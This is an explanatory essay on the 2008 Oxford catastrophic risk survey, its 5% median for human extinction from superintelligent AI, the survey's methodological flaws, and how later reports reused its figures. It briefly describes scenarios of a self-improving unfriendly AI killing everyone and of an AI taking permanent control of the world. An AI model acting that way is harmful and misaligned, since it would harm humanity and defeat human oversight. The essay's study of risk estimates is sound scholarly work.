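# The 2008 Oxford survey of global catastrophic risks and its 5% estimate of human extinction from AI

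## How the survey was done and what it found

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two researchers at the University of Oxford, ran an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophes. They asked participants to guess how likely various disasters were before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) reports a median estimate (the middle one when all are put in order) of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19% for human extinction from any cause. Sandberg and Bostrom did not define "superintelligent AI", which usually means an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

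### The institute and the conference

Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about the future of civilisation. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Sandberg joined in January 2006, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, later deteriorated. The faculty froze fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to the farewell statement on its website.

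In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute was small, and AI was not yet a core part of its academic research. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, remembers three salaried researchers besides the director in those early years, and a major focus on the ethics of human enhancement. He writes that members already counted AI among the risks that worried them most. AI became a main research topic only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI outgrew that book and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). The survey therefore predates the institute's years as a centre of AI safety research.

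The conference ran from 17 to 20 July 2008 at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Its subject was global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale, up to and including extinction. The first evening doubled as the launch of a book of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom had edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. The two organised the meeting to bring some of the book's authors together, as the bioethicist James Hughes, one of the speakers, explained in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008). Other people could register and pay a fee; the Future of Humanity Institute's *Registration Form* (2008) offered students a reduced rate of £40. Ronald Bailey, a science journalist whose travel the institute paid for, found a "small, and rather dapper audience" in the hall on the first evening, he wrote in Reason's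 *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*

The programme listed 21 talks by 24 speakers (Future of Humanity Institute, 2008). Four talks dealt with astronomy. David Morrison and William Napier spoke on asteroids and comets, Arnon Dar on exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts, and Fred Adams on the fate of the universe over trillions of years. Joseph Cirincione covered nuclear war, and William Potter and Gary Ackerman covered nuclear terrorism. John Oxford spoke on the 1918 influenza pandemic and Ali Nouri on the misuse of biotechnology. Other talks covered insurance, climate change, ecological diversity, social collapse and the fear that physics experiments might go badly wrong. Several speakers discussed how hard it is to think about such risks. Sandberg and two co-authors contributed a talk on low-probability risks. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008),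 they argued that a very small calculated probability is suspect when the chance of a flaw in the calculation is much larger.

Judging by the titles, one of the 21 talks was about AI and one was about molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical way of building products atom by atom. They came back to back on the last morning. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who had also given a general talk on the Friday, argued that an AI with access to its own source code could rewrite and improve itself very fast. He said people would get one chance to make such a system friendly and would have nowhere to hide if they failed. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology then described desktop factories that could make almost any product, including weapons, and warned that the power of those weapons would tempt their owners to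 strike first. Bailey, who summarised both talks in Reason's *The End of Humanity*, added that the presenters did not think nuclear war or nuclear terrorism could end the species, and he singled out AI and nanotechnology as the two risks that could.

AI did not dominate the meeting, though. Bailey's report of Bostrom's opening remarks lists nuclear war, engineered plagues and nanotechnology arms races among the biggest risks and does not mention AI. Four days after the meeting ended, Sandberg summed up the mood in a blog post, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008). The top concerns about humanity's survival seemed to him to be bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning extinction events that nobody had yet thought of. He considered all of these improbable at the time but likely to grow more dangerous.

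### The questionnaire

Sandberg and Bostrom named eight risks and asked respondents for a "best guess" at the chance of each causing three levels of harm before 2100: at least one million dead, at least one billion dead, and human extinction. They also asked for the overall chance of extinction by 2100, so a complete form contained 25 probabilities. Respondents could add risks of their own and say what they would recommend to policymakers.

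The published report does not reproduce the questionnaire, so the row labels in its results table are the best guide to the wording. For wars, nuclear wars and acts of nuclear terrorism, the labels refer to everyone killed in all such events up to 2100. For pandemics and nanotechnology accidents, they refer to the single worst event. Many small wars could therefore reach a million deaths in total, but a single pandemic had to kill that many. Some rows also overlap, since every nuclear war is a war and a war fought with nanotechnology weapons would belong in two rows.

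The survey's lowest level of harm was one million dead, and it is unclear whether that would count as a global catastrophe under the institute's own definition. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a page on the conference website, the institute held that a disaster with 10,000 deaths would not count and one with 10 million would, but it declined to draw the line more exactly.

When asked what else worried them, several respondents named a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, ecological and resource crises, or risks not yet identified. Others mentioned asteroid and comet impacts, genocide, electromagnetic pulses, bad crisis management, high-tech attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems, contamination brought back by space probes, and a decline in quality assurance. The conference included talks on asteroids and climate change, but the questionnaire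 did not list either as a risk. Someone also listed physics research, although Sandberg wrote on his blog that nobody at the meeting took physics disasters seriously.

Respondents' advice to policymakers tended to focus on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten humanity's survival. They also wanted to reduce stocks of highly enriched uranium and make weapons harder to launch by accident. Some suggested global rules for biotechnology, or an international body to study catastrophic risk, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Some also supported early-warning systems, refuges, and making societies more resilient.

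The respondents disagreed about AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement. Some proposed that governments avoid funding these technologies. Others proposed crash programmes to make sure that the right people got them first, understood the risks and could use the technologies against other dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many respondents held each view.

A workshop for policymakers followed on 21 July, and many of its participants had been at the conference. Tickell (2008), *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists six main recommendations, including work on enriched uranium and an international process for assessing biotechnology. None is specifically about AI or nanotechnology, the two subjects with the highest extinction estimates in the survey.

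### The results

These are all the medians that Sandberg and Bostrom published, each for the period up to 2100:

| Risk | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
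| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The ranking of the risks changes a good deal as the death toll rises. Respondents thought a natural pandemic with a million deaths more likely than not, but their median estimate of the chance of one killing everybody was one in two thousand. AI rises in the ranking. By median estimates, it is seventh of the eight risks at a million deaths, ahead only of nanotechnology accidents. It ties for fifth with natural pandemics at a billion deaths, and for first with nanotechnology weapons at extinction.

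People often cite the 5% estimate for AI without mentioning that the same respondents gave the same median estimate for extinction from nanotechnology weapons, which, like superintelligent AI, did not exist in 2008. The respondents also thought these weapons considerably more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people.

### Reading the AI row

The 5% is an unconditional probability: it assumes nothing about whether anyone builds superintelligent AI before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask how likely that was. A respondent who had thought the matter through would have had to multiply two numbers:

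chance of extinction by AI = chance that superintelligent AI exists before 2100 × chance that it then kills everyone before 2100

People with very different views could have given the same answer of 5%. Someone who was certain that superintelligent AI would arrive by the survey's deadline thought it had a 5% chance of ending humanity. Someone who gave its arrival a 50% chance must have put the risk at 10% if it did arrive, and someone who gave its arrival a 10% chance must have put that risk at 50%. The survey cannot distinguish between these respondents. It is therefore a mistake to quote the figure as the risk of extinction "if we build superintelligent AI". Anyone who answered 5% but was not certain that it would arrive believed that risk was higher than 5%.

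The 5% estimate also covers only human extinction. It excludes cases where an AI takes permanent control of the world but leaves most people alive. Many researchers would call that an existential catastrophe, a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The 5% median for extinction from AI is about 26% of the 19% median for extinction from any cause. This ratio is only a rough indication of AI's share of the risk, because the two medians come from separate questions and may reflect different respondents' answers. Respondents also did not have to make their estimates for individual risks add up to their overall estimate. The eight extinction medians for individual risks sum to 17.6%, not far below 19%, but that sum counts nuclear war twice and omits every risk that was not on the form.

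In the AI row, the estimates for at least a billion deaths and for extinction are both 5%. Extinction would also involve more than a billion deaths, so if one person had given both answers, that person would believe that any AI disaster that killed at least a billion people would kill everyone. By the same reasoning, the chance that a disaster killing at least a billion people causes extinction would be one in ten for nuclear war (1% divided by 10%), one in five for an engineered pandemic, and one in two for nanotechnology weapons.

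This fits what Yudkowsky told the audience. By Bailey's account, he described an unfriendly AI killing everyone without a final battle. Unlike a war or a virus, a hostile agent could find people wherever they are. The pattern may well reflect a view, common among the attendees, that the risk from AI is close to all-or-nothing.

Still, the medians are weak evidence for this, because a ratio of two medians can differ widely from the ratio that a typical respondent had in mind. For example, five hypothetical respondents might put the chance of a billion deaths at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%, and the chance of extinction, in the same order, at 0.1%, 0.2%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Both medians are 5%, as in the survey, but only the third respondent thinks that a billion deaths would certainly mean extinction. The other four put the chance between 10% and 25%, and the median of the five ratios is 12.5%. Rounding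 makes the medians weaker evidence still, since people guessing at small probabilities tend to choose 1%, 5% or 10%. Blank answers may also have an effect, because Sandberg and Bostrom dropped them before taking the medians, so the two figures may come from slightly different groups of people. Settling the question would require each person's pair of answers.

### What the report leaves out

Sandberg and Bostrom do not print those pairs. They plot the individual answers in an appendix as grey dots, shifted slightly so that readers can tell them apart, with a bar at the median. The report does not list the answers as numbers, and it gives no average and no range or other measure of spread. A median of 5% could come from answers that were nearly the same or from answers ranging from almost zero to more than 50%, and only the plots give readers a sense of which.

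They also do not state how many people answered, and neither do the institute's notices about the survey on the conference website. Counting the dots for one question would at best show how many people answered that question, since anyone who left it blank would have no dot. Without the number of forms handed out, readers cannot calculate a response rate or tell whether the medians reflect the views of most attendees or only a small share of them.

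The report also has no information on who the respondents were. They could have included speakers, paying delegates, students and the institute's own staff. The report does not break the answers down by field, and a comet specialist's answer about AI would count as much as an AI specialist's. Few AI specialists may have responded, but this is a guess based on the programme, which had one talk on AI.

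The Future of Humanity Institute also doesn't specify which day the survey took place, stating on the conference website only that it was "during the conference". The day matters because participants who answered on Friday would not yet have heard the talks on AI and nanotechnology, while those who answered at lunch on Sunday would have just heard both, and then heard Sandberg and his colleagues explain how estimates of improbable catastrophes go wrong.

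## Whether the sample and the method can be trusted

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take their results "with a grain of salt". They noted that some of the blank answers they dropped may have meant that the respondent put the chance at zero. They also thought that many psychological biases had probably affected the answers, including unpacking bias (judging an event more likely when its possible causes are listed separately), the availability heuristic (judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind), and optimism and pessimism. They did not say how much these biases had raised or lowered the estimates.

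In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, his blog post about the conference, Sandberg wrote that simply having people estimate likelihoods invites bias and politics, and that people mix up probability with concern. He did not mention the survey, but the remark applies to it. Someone who thinks governments neglect AI may give a high estimate to show how much the subject matters, and a form that also asks for advice to policymakers could encourage that. Sandberg added that practically every disagreement at the meeting was about some kind of probability, and that even sensible estimates have a decent chance of being wrong.

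### Who was in the room

Neither warning covers the choice of respondents, which became the main point of dispute when the survey came up on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. By mid-August 2010 a member, XiXiDu, had posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, asking what evidence supported the warnings of Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. One commenter cited the survey's medians of 19% for all causes and 5% for AI. Another objected that the respondents were self-selected, because people who go to a conference on catastrophic risk already think the risk is high.

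The objection drew two replies. The first was that most attendees were experts on asteroids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and other subjects rather than AI, yet AI still made up more than a quarter of the total risk in their estimates. The second was that people may dismiss the danger without thinking about it and raise their estimates as they learn more. On that view, the attendees gave high estimates because they knew the most.

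Self-selection can change a median substantially. If 100 out of 1,000 academics put the risk of extinction at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%, the median is 1%. If half of the more worried group go to a conference on the subject, but only one in twenty of the others do, there will be 50 worried attendees and 45 unworried ones, and a poll at the conference would give a median of 20%.

It is harder to tell how much self-selection affected the Oxford survey. The conference covered catastrophes in general, so it probably attracted people who worried about them. An astronomer who came because of comets might still consider superintelligent AI a fantasy, so self-selection may have raised the 19% estimate for overall extinction risk more than the 5% estimate for AI. On the other hand, the hosts counted AI among the risks that worried them most, and if many of the institute's staff filled in the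 form, they could have raised the AI median. The organisers also invited some of the speakers because they had written for the book, so the sample partly reflects Bostrom's and Ćirković's choice of authors.

The reply about non-specialists has some merit, because people who work on a danger have reasons to rate it highly, and a comet researcher's career doesn't depend on AI. But the commenter was describing the people at the conference, and nobody outside the institute knows which of them returned the form. Even if the description fits the respondents, having no personal stake in AI doesn't mean they knew much about it. Someone with no view of their own might have picked one up from the single talk on the subject or from conversation over lunch.

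The reply about knowledge also conflicts with the one about specialists. If most respondents worked on other risks, they were not the people who knew the most about AI. They may have known more than the general public about how catastrophes unfold. That knowledge would help them assess wars and pandemics, but it is much less clear that it would help them judge whether a machine could outthink humanity before 2100.

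People at a conference on catastrophic risk gave high estimates, and both sides in the exchange could explain why. The attendees may have come because they were already worried, or they may have become worried by learning about the subject. A single poll of attendees can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require answers from comparable experts who did not attend, or from the same people before and after they studied the subject, and Sandberg and Bostrom collected neither. Even if studying the subject were found to raise estimates, the higher estimates might not be more accurate, since people can also persuade one another of something false.

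### Blank answers

A small invented example shows how much blank answers could matter. Suppose nine people estimate the chance of human extinction from AI, and their answers in order are 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The median is the fifth answer, 5%. Four more people leave the question blank. If they did so because they thought the chance was zero, counting their answers as 0% gives a list of 13 that starts with five zeros. The median is then the seventh answer, 1%, so dropping the blanks made the median five times as high.

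Counting even one blank as zero would lower the median to 3.5%, and counting two would lower it to 2%. A median is sensitive to missing answers when the answers near the middle are far apart. It is still often a good choice for a survey like this, because it limits the effect of a single extreme answer, such as 99%.

Dropping the blanks could also have made the medians too low. People leave questions blank because they are tired, because they feel unqualified, or because they think a risk is serious but can't put a number on it. If the four missing people in the example had each believed the chance was 20%, the true median would be 10%. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned only the possibility that blanks stood for zeros, which does seem the most likely source of error in the AI and nanotechnology rows. A person who regards superintelligent AI as science fiction might well skip that row, while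 few people would have no opinion on whether wars will kill a million people by 2100. If so, dropping the blanks raised the estimates for the more speculative risks relative to those for the familiar ones.

Sandberg and Bostrom published neither the number of blanks in each row nor a second set of medians with the blanks counted as zeros, so readers cannot tell how much the blanks affected the medians.

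Gaps in the data don't bias the results when they occur at random. AI Impacts, a research group, explains in the *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers that it showed most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents, chosen at random. The people who saw a question were therefore an unbiased sample of everyone who took part. In the Oxford survey, respondents chose which questions to answer, and their reasons may have been connected with their views.

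### Unpacking bias

Sandberg and Bostrom's other named concern, unpacking bias, comes from experimental psychology. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has a certain "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it feels, and people compare the support for the competing possibilities:

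judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

The support for a broad description is usually less than the combined support for its parts, because a list of the parts reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked and makes each one more vivid. Suppose a person's support is 1 for "human extinction by 2100" and 9 for "human survival". That person will put the chance of extinction at 10%. If the person sees a list of three specific causes and has a support of 0.5 for each, the total for extinction becomes 1.5 and the estimate rises to about 14%, although the person has learned nothing new.

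Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a draft chapter for the book launched at the conference, describes a related study in which researchers asked three groups of business students about to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. The group offered cover for the flight home alone would pay $17.19 on average, compared with $13.90 for the group offered cover for both flights and $7.44 for the group offered cover for the entire trip. The students would pay more to insure against a specific danger than against a broader one that included it.

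In the Oxford survey, this bias could have raised the estimate for each of the eight risks, because the form named them separately. It could also have raised the overall estimate if people answered that question after the others, as the order of the results table suggests. The form also split some subjects more finely than others. Nanotechnology had separate rows for weapons and accidents, and pandemics had separate rows for natural and engineered ones, but AI had only one row. Any increase from splitting a subject would therefore have raised the estimates for nanotechnology relative to those for AI.

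The published medians seem to offer a way to check whether people overrated the separate risks. If they did, their estimates for those risks should add up to more than their overall estimate. The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6%, which slightly overstates the total because addition counts twice any future in which two catastrophes would each have been enough. If the risks are independent, multiplying the chances of surviving each one gives an 83.6% chance of surviving them all, and so a 16.4% chance of extinction. Both totals are below the stated median of 19%, and the difference leaves a little room for risks that were not on the form. At first sight, then, the respondents were consistent and did not show this bias.

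A table of medians can't show whether respondents' estimates were consistent, because medians don't add up the way one person's estimates do. Suppose three respondents each assess three risks. Each gives 15% to a different risk, 1% to each of the other two, and 17% overall, so all three are consistent. Yet the median for every risk is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%, while the overall median is 17%. If the same three people had given 9% overall, their separate estimates would add up to nearly twice that, a severe case of the inconsistency that unpacking bias produces. The medians would still add up to only 3%, well below the overall figure, so they would not reveal the bias.

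The rows of the table also overlap and leave out some risks. They count nuclear war twice, and removing its own row lowers the simple sum to 16.6%. They omit the dangers that respondents added themselves, such as totalitarian world government and disasters that nobody has thought of yet. The form had no question about how likely these were. A combined chance of 1% or 2% would fit the published numbers well, but 10% would make the parts add up to far more than the overall estimate.

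To properly test whether the list raised people's estimates, Sandberg and Bostrom could easily have given a random half of the participants a form with only the overall question. A lower median in that half would have been evidence that it did.

Two other biases may have skewed the estimates in opposite directions. Yudkowsky cites evidence that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, for example, the chance of at least one is 52%. Extinction by 2100 could come about in many ways, so this bias would make the 19% estimate too low. People also overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. This would make the 5% estimate too high, because extinction from AI depends both on whether superintelligent AI arrives and on what it then does.

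The availability heuristic could also have biased the estimates in either direction. Yudkowsky describes research in which people greatly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur, and their errors closely followed how often newspapers reported each cause. Four days of talks about disasters might have had a similar effect. But Yudkowsky also expected people to underestimate the risk of extinction, because nobody has lived through one. There is no way to tell from the survey which effect was stronger.

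### Whether the answers were independent

According to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), taking the median of many guesses makes sense only if each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and judges independently of the others. Individual errors then tend to cancel out as the group grows.

For example, suppose that each of 25 people has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a risk is above or below 1%. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 85% of the time, which puts the median answer on the correct side of 1%. If all 25 adopt the same speaker's opinion, the majority will be right 60% of the time, no better than one person, and a larger group would not help.

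Beard and colleagues cite the Oxford survey in discussing the limits of this approach, and quote its "grain of salt" passage. They point out that people often fill in such surveys at conferences, where it is hard to keep them from influencing one another. The Oxford participants shared talks, meals and hosts. If they answered after Yudkowsky's talk, the 5% may partly reflect how persuasive he was. Beard and colleagues think anonymous participation from home would reduce the problem but might not remove it, because people in a small research field already know one another's views.

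### How the method compares with others

The review by Beard and colleagues, republished as a book chapter in 2024, covers 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. Just under half of their sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. Every source on AI did so, which is not surprising because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, as there is for asteroid impacts.

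The reviewers rated each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well it uses the limited evidence. Handling of uncertainty includes whether it gives people a way to express doubt and correct for bias. Accessibility is whether a small research group could carry it out, and utility is whether the results are credible and help with decisions. The scale runs from very low to high. These are three of their ratings:

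| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey that combines many opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings, which Beard and colleagues call informal, apply to surveys as a class. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted every answer, which many quick polls do not do, but the Oxford survey is otherwise a weak example. They did not report the number of respondents, ask people how sure they were, or record anyone's reasons. A rating of "medium" for rigour is therefore probably too high for this survey.

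The reviewers would like more use of structured methods, particularly for AI. The best known is the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A panel of experts answers the questions separately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. The experts can revise their estimates in a second round and sometimes in later ones. In a newer version, the IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"), participants argue with one another directly but submit their final numbers anonymously and don't have to reach agreement.

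One of the review's examples bears on both the blank answers and the LessWrong dispute. David Manheim, a risk researcher, asked specialists in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people. Many disputed that it could happen. On a paper form, they might have written zero or left the answer blank. Manheim instead asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still considered it impossible, and that person could now explain why. This fits the suggestion that people dismiss unfamiliar dangers before thinking about them, but the same result could be expected if a determined interviewer had persuaded them.

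Structured methods also have weaknesses. They take time and skill. Beard and colleagues warn that some panellists go along with the group to avoid trouble, and that discussion can push others toward extreme views. Another approach gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, but nobody can test a person's skill at predicting human extinction. The choice of experts can also bias any of these methods. A Delphi study of the same attendees would have recorded their reasons and made their answers more independent, but the sample would still have been limited to the kind of people who go to a conference on catastrophic risk.

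## How later writers used the figures

Commenters on LessWrong were citing the survey's medians by 2010, and researchers soon did the same. How much the survey's weaknesses matter depends on what a writer uses the numbers for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three purposes. Someone deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost needs an accurate probability. Someone choosing which of two dangers to tackle first may only need to know which is likelier. A rough number is often enough for someone who wants to draw attention to a subject, or to fill a gap so that other work can go ahead. They warn that people can easily misuse a number meant to draw attention by basing spending decisions on it.

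### Bostrom's footnote

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) argued that reducing existential risk should be a dominant aim for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. He wrote that people who have examined the issue typically put total existential risk this century at 10% to 20%. In a footnote to that sentence, he cited the survey's 19% median for extinction from any cause.

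Bostrom kept most of the caveats. He called the survey an informal poll, said that the respondents might not represent the wider expert community, and added that the most reasonable estimate could be much higher or lower. He also described the respondents as "mainly academic experts", a detail missing from the 2008 report. Having helped run the survey, he was in a position to know, but he gave no numbers, and the description makes the poll sound more authoritative.

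The only other source the footnote cites for Bostrom's "typical" range is the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006), which used a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. That comes to about 9.5% over a century, so the Stern Review and the poll, which Bostrom had helped run, are close to opposite ends of the range. Stern did not mean his number as a forecast. He needed a rate for discounting future benefits, and Rowe and Beard explain that he chose the highest one he thought he could justify.

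The poll's 19% also covers only extinction, but the claim it supports is about all existential catastrophes. If the respondents were right, total existential risk would be at least 19%, and possibly above Bostrom's range.

His main argument doesn't depend on the figure. He calculates that Earth could support at least 10^16 future human lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation:

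10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

This holds whether the total risk is 19% or 2%, provided someone can achieve the reduction. The 19% figure only helps persuade readers that the danger deserves attention, and a rough number is enough for that.

### The Global Challenges Foundation's report

The survey had a larger role in a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm organisation concerned with worldwide risks. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, gathered probabilities for twelve dangers and gave a "best current estimate" wherever they could find one. They used two levels of harm:

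- An **infinite impact** is either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery.
- The **infinite threshold** is a lower bar. An event reaches it if it could set off a chain of events leading to the collapse of civilisation and later to an infinite impact.

Pamlin and Armstrong cite the Oxford survey for four of the twelve dangers. This table compares their estimates with the survey's nearest medians:

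| Risk | Survey: extinction before 2100 | Infinite threshold, next 100 years | Infinite impact, next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Synthetic biology | 2% (engineered pandemic) | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Unknown risks | not asked | 5% | 0.1% |

Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for synthetic biology is 200 times lower than the survey's median for an engineered pandemic, and their estimate for nanotechnology is 500 times lower than its median for nanotechnology weapons. If they had accepted the survey's medians, their estimates should have been higher than the survey's, because an infinite impact is a wider category than extinction and their period is slightly longer. They list several other sources for both risks but do not explain how they combined them, so readers cannot tell how much weight they gave the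 survey.

For AI they had only one other source, a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel and the comments under it. Their 0–10% range is centred on the survey's 5%, though they don't say they chose it for that reason. They gave the same range for both levels of harm because, they wrote, most experts assume that an AI able to cross the threshold could also cause an infinite impact. The survey likewise gives 5% for both a billion deaths from AI and human extinction from AI. The two are not independent evidence that AI risk is all-or-nothing, because the survey was one of their sources.

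The estimate for unknown risks is the hardest to defend. Rowe and Beard pointed out that the survey is its only source, and the endnotes confirm this, but the survey had no question about how likely unknown risks were. Subtracting the eight separate extinction medians from the overall 19% leaves 1.4%, which matches neither 5% nor 0.1%, so the source of those two numbers remains unexplained.

The endnotes also misstate the survey's title as "Global catastrophic risks survey: civil wars 98.3". The extra words probably come from the results table, where the row for wars, including civil wars, begins with 98%. Rowe and Beard copied the wrong title when they listed the 2015 report's sources, and in one place "98.3" became "8.3".

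Pamlin and Armstrong described the AI estimates as guesstimates by a small group of interested experts, many with a passion for AI. They warned that some of their figures needed "a large grain of salt", and called them placeholders until someone could apply better methods. But in the entries for the four risks, they didn't mention that the survey was an informal poll at a conference.

The survey and the report also had people in common. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which hosted one of the report's two workshops, and the report's acknowledgements include both Bostrom and Sandberg. These links may help explain why its authors knew of an obscure five-page survey, and are another reason not to count the report as a separate judgement.

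### The 2% estimate in biosecurity

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used the survey in estimating how much it would cost to save a year of life by reducing the risk of extinction from biological weapons and related threats. The answer depends heavily on the size of the risk. If a programme removes a fixed share of the risk at a fixed price, saving each life-year costs one-hundredth as much when the risk is 100 times higher.

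According to Rowe and Beard's summary, "Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" (2017) estimated the risk from pandemics in three ways. For one of them, it used the survey's median estimates of extinction risk, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one, while acknowledging the survey's weaknesses.

Another was to start from a risk assessment of laboratory research on dangerous pathogens, which put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research took place in the United States. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe. The upper end works out as follows:

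0.1% × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 = 0.00008% a year

In their remaining approach, they extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars, where deadlier events are rarer. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, they estimated a 0.00014% chance of extinction a year. This figure follows if the chance that an attack kills at least N people is 1 divided by the square root of N, so that about one attack in 70,000 would kill at least five billion people. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size would eventually lead to extinction. A similar calculation for biological warfare gave 0.00005%.

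Comparing these results with the survey requires converting its 2% to an annual rate, which is about 0.022% if the risk is spread evenly over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100.

| Basis of the estimate | Annual risk | How many times higher the survey's figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median, engineered pandemic | 0.022% | – |
| Pathogen research, upper end | 0.00008% | about 270 |
| Pathogen research, lower end | 0.0000016% | about 14,000 |
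| Terrorism | 0.00014% | about 160 |
| Biological warfare | 0.00005% | about 440 |

The survey question covered engineered pandemics from any source, so adding the calculated risks together gives a fairer comparison. Even with the upper end for pathogen research, they total 0.00027% a year, about one-eightieth of the survey's figure. The total is also about half the survey's median for a natural pandemic.

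This gap doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong. The calculations also depend on guesses, above all the one-in-10,000 chance that a pandemic becomes an existential catastrophe. Rowe and Beard say that Millett and Snyder-Beattie meant this as a realistic lower bound, to support their case that the field was neglected. Extrapolating from past attacks also assumes that future weapons will follow the old pattern, while the respondents may have been thinking of much better ones. But readers can challenge each of these assumptions and recalculate, whereas the survey gave no reasoning for its 2% that they could check.

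Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that the probability of extinction from bioweapons may be "extremely low", a phrase that fits the calculations better than it fits a 2% chance by 2100. They estimate that saving a life-year would probably cost between 10 cents and tens of dollars, if future lives count. Using several approaches was sensible because a reader who distrusts the survey can set it aside and still follow the argument.

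### Lists of estimates

Rowe and Beard ended their paper with a catalogue of published estimates and the method behind each. Its four entries for AI include the survey's 5% "before 2100" and the 0–10% range from the 2015 report. Because that report relied on the Oxford respondents, anyone counting the entries as separate opinions would count those respondents twice.

The catalogue has only one entry each for synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown risks, and all three come from Pamlin and Armstrong. Pamlin and Armstrong say that they assembled existing estimates, and participants in the two workshops discussed which dangers to include. Rowe and Beard describe the method as expert opinion and mention the workshops, so a reader could easily think that specialists met and worked out the probabilities. Rowe and Beard's footnotes do name the underlying sources, including the survey.

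Michael Aird compiled a more thorough public spreadsheet in connection with his work at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Aird (2020) lists all eight extinction medians for separate risks, along with the 19%, and identifies them as medians. He warns that the spreadsheet's estimates are probably not very independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's numbers, and advises users to check the original sources.

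Aird also corrected a mistake about dates. He quotes a note in the appendix to the 2020 review by Beard and colleagues, which states that the survey's predictions for separate risks had no time frame. Aird was not certain this was wrong, but he was right to think so, since Sandberg and Bostrom asked about disasters before 2100. In 2018, Rowe and Beard had given the correct date for AI, so the mistake seems to have entered during later work on the catalogue. The end date matters because a 5% chance of extinction this century is a much stronger claim than a 5% chance at some point in the future, and because nobody could convert the figure into an annual rate without it.

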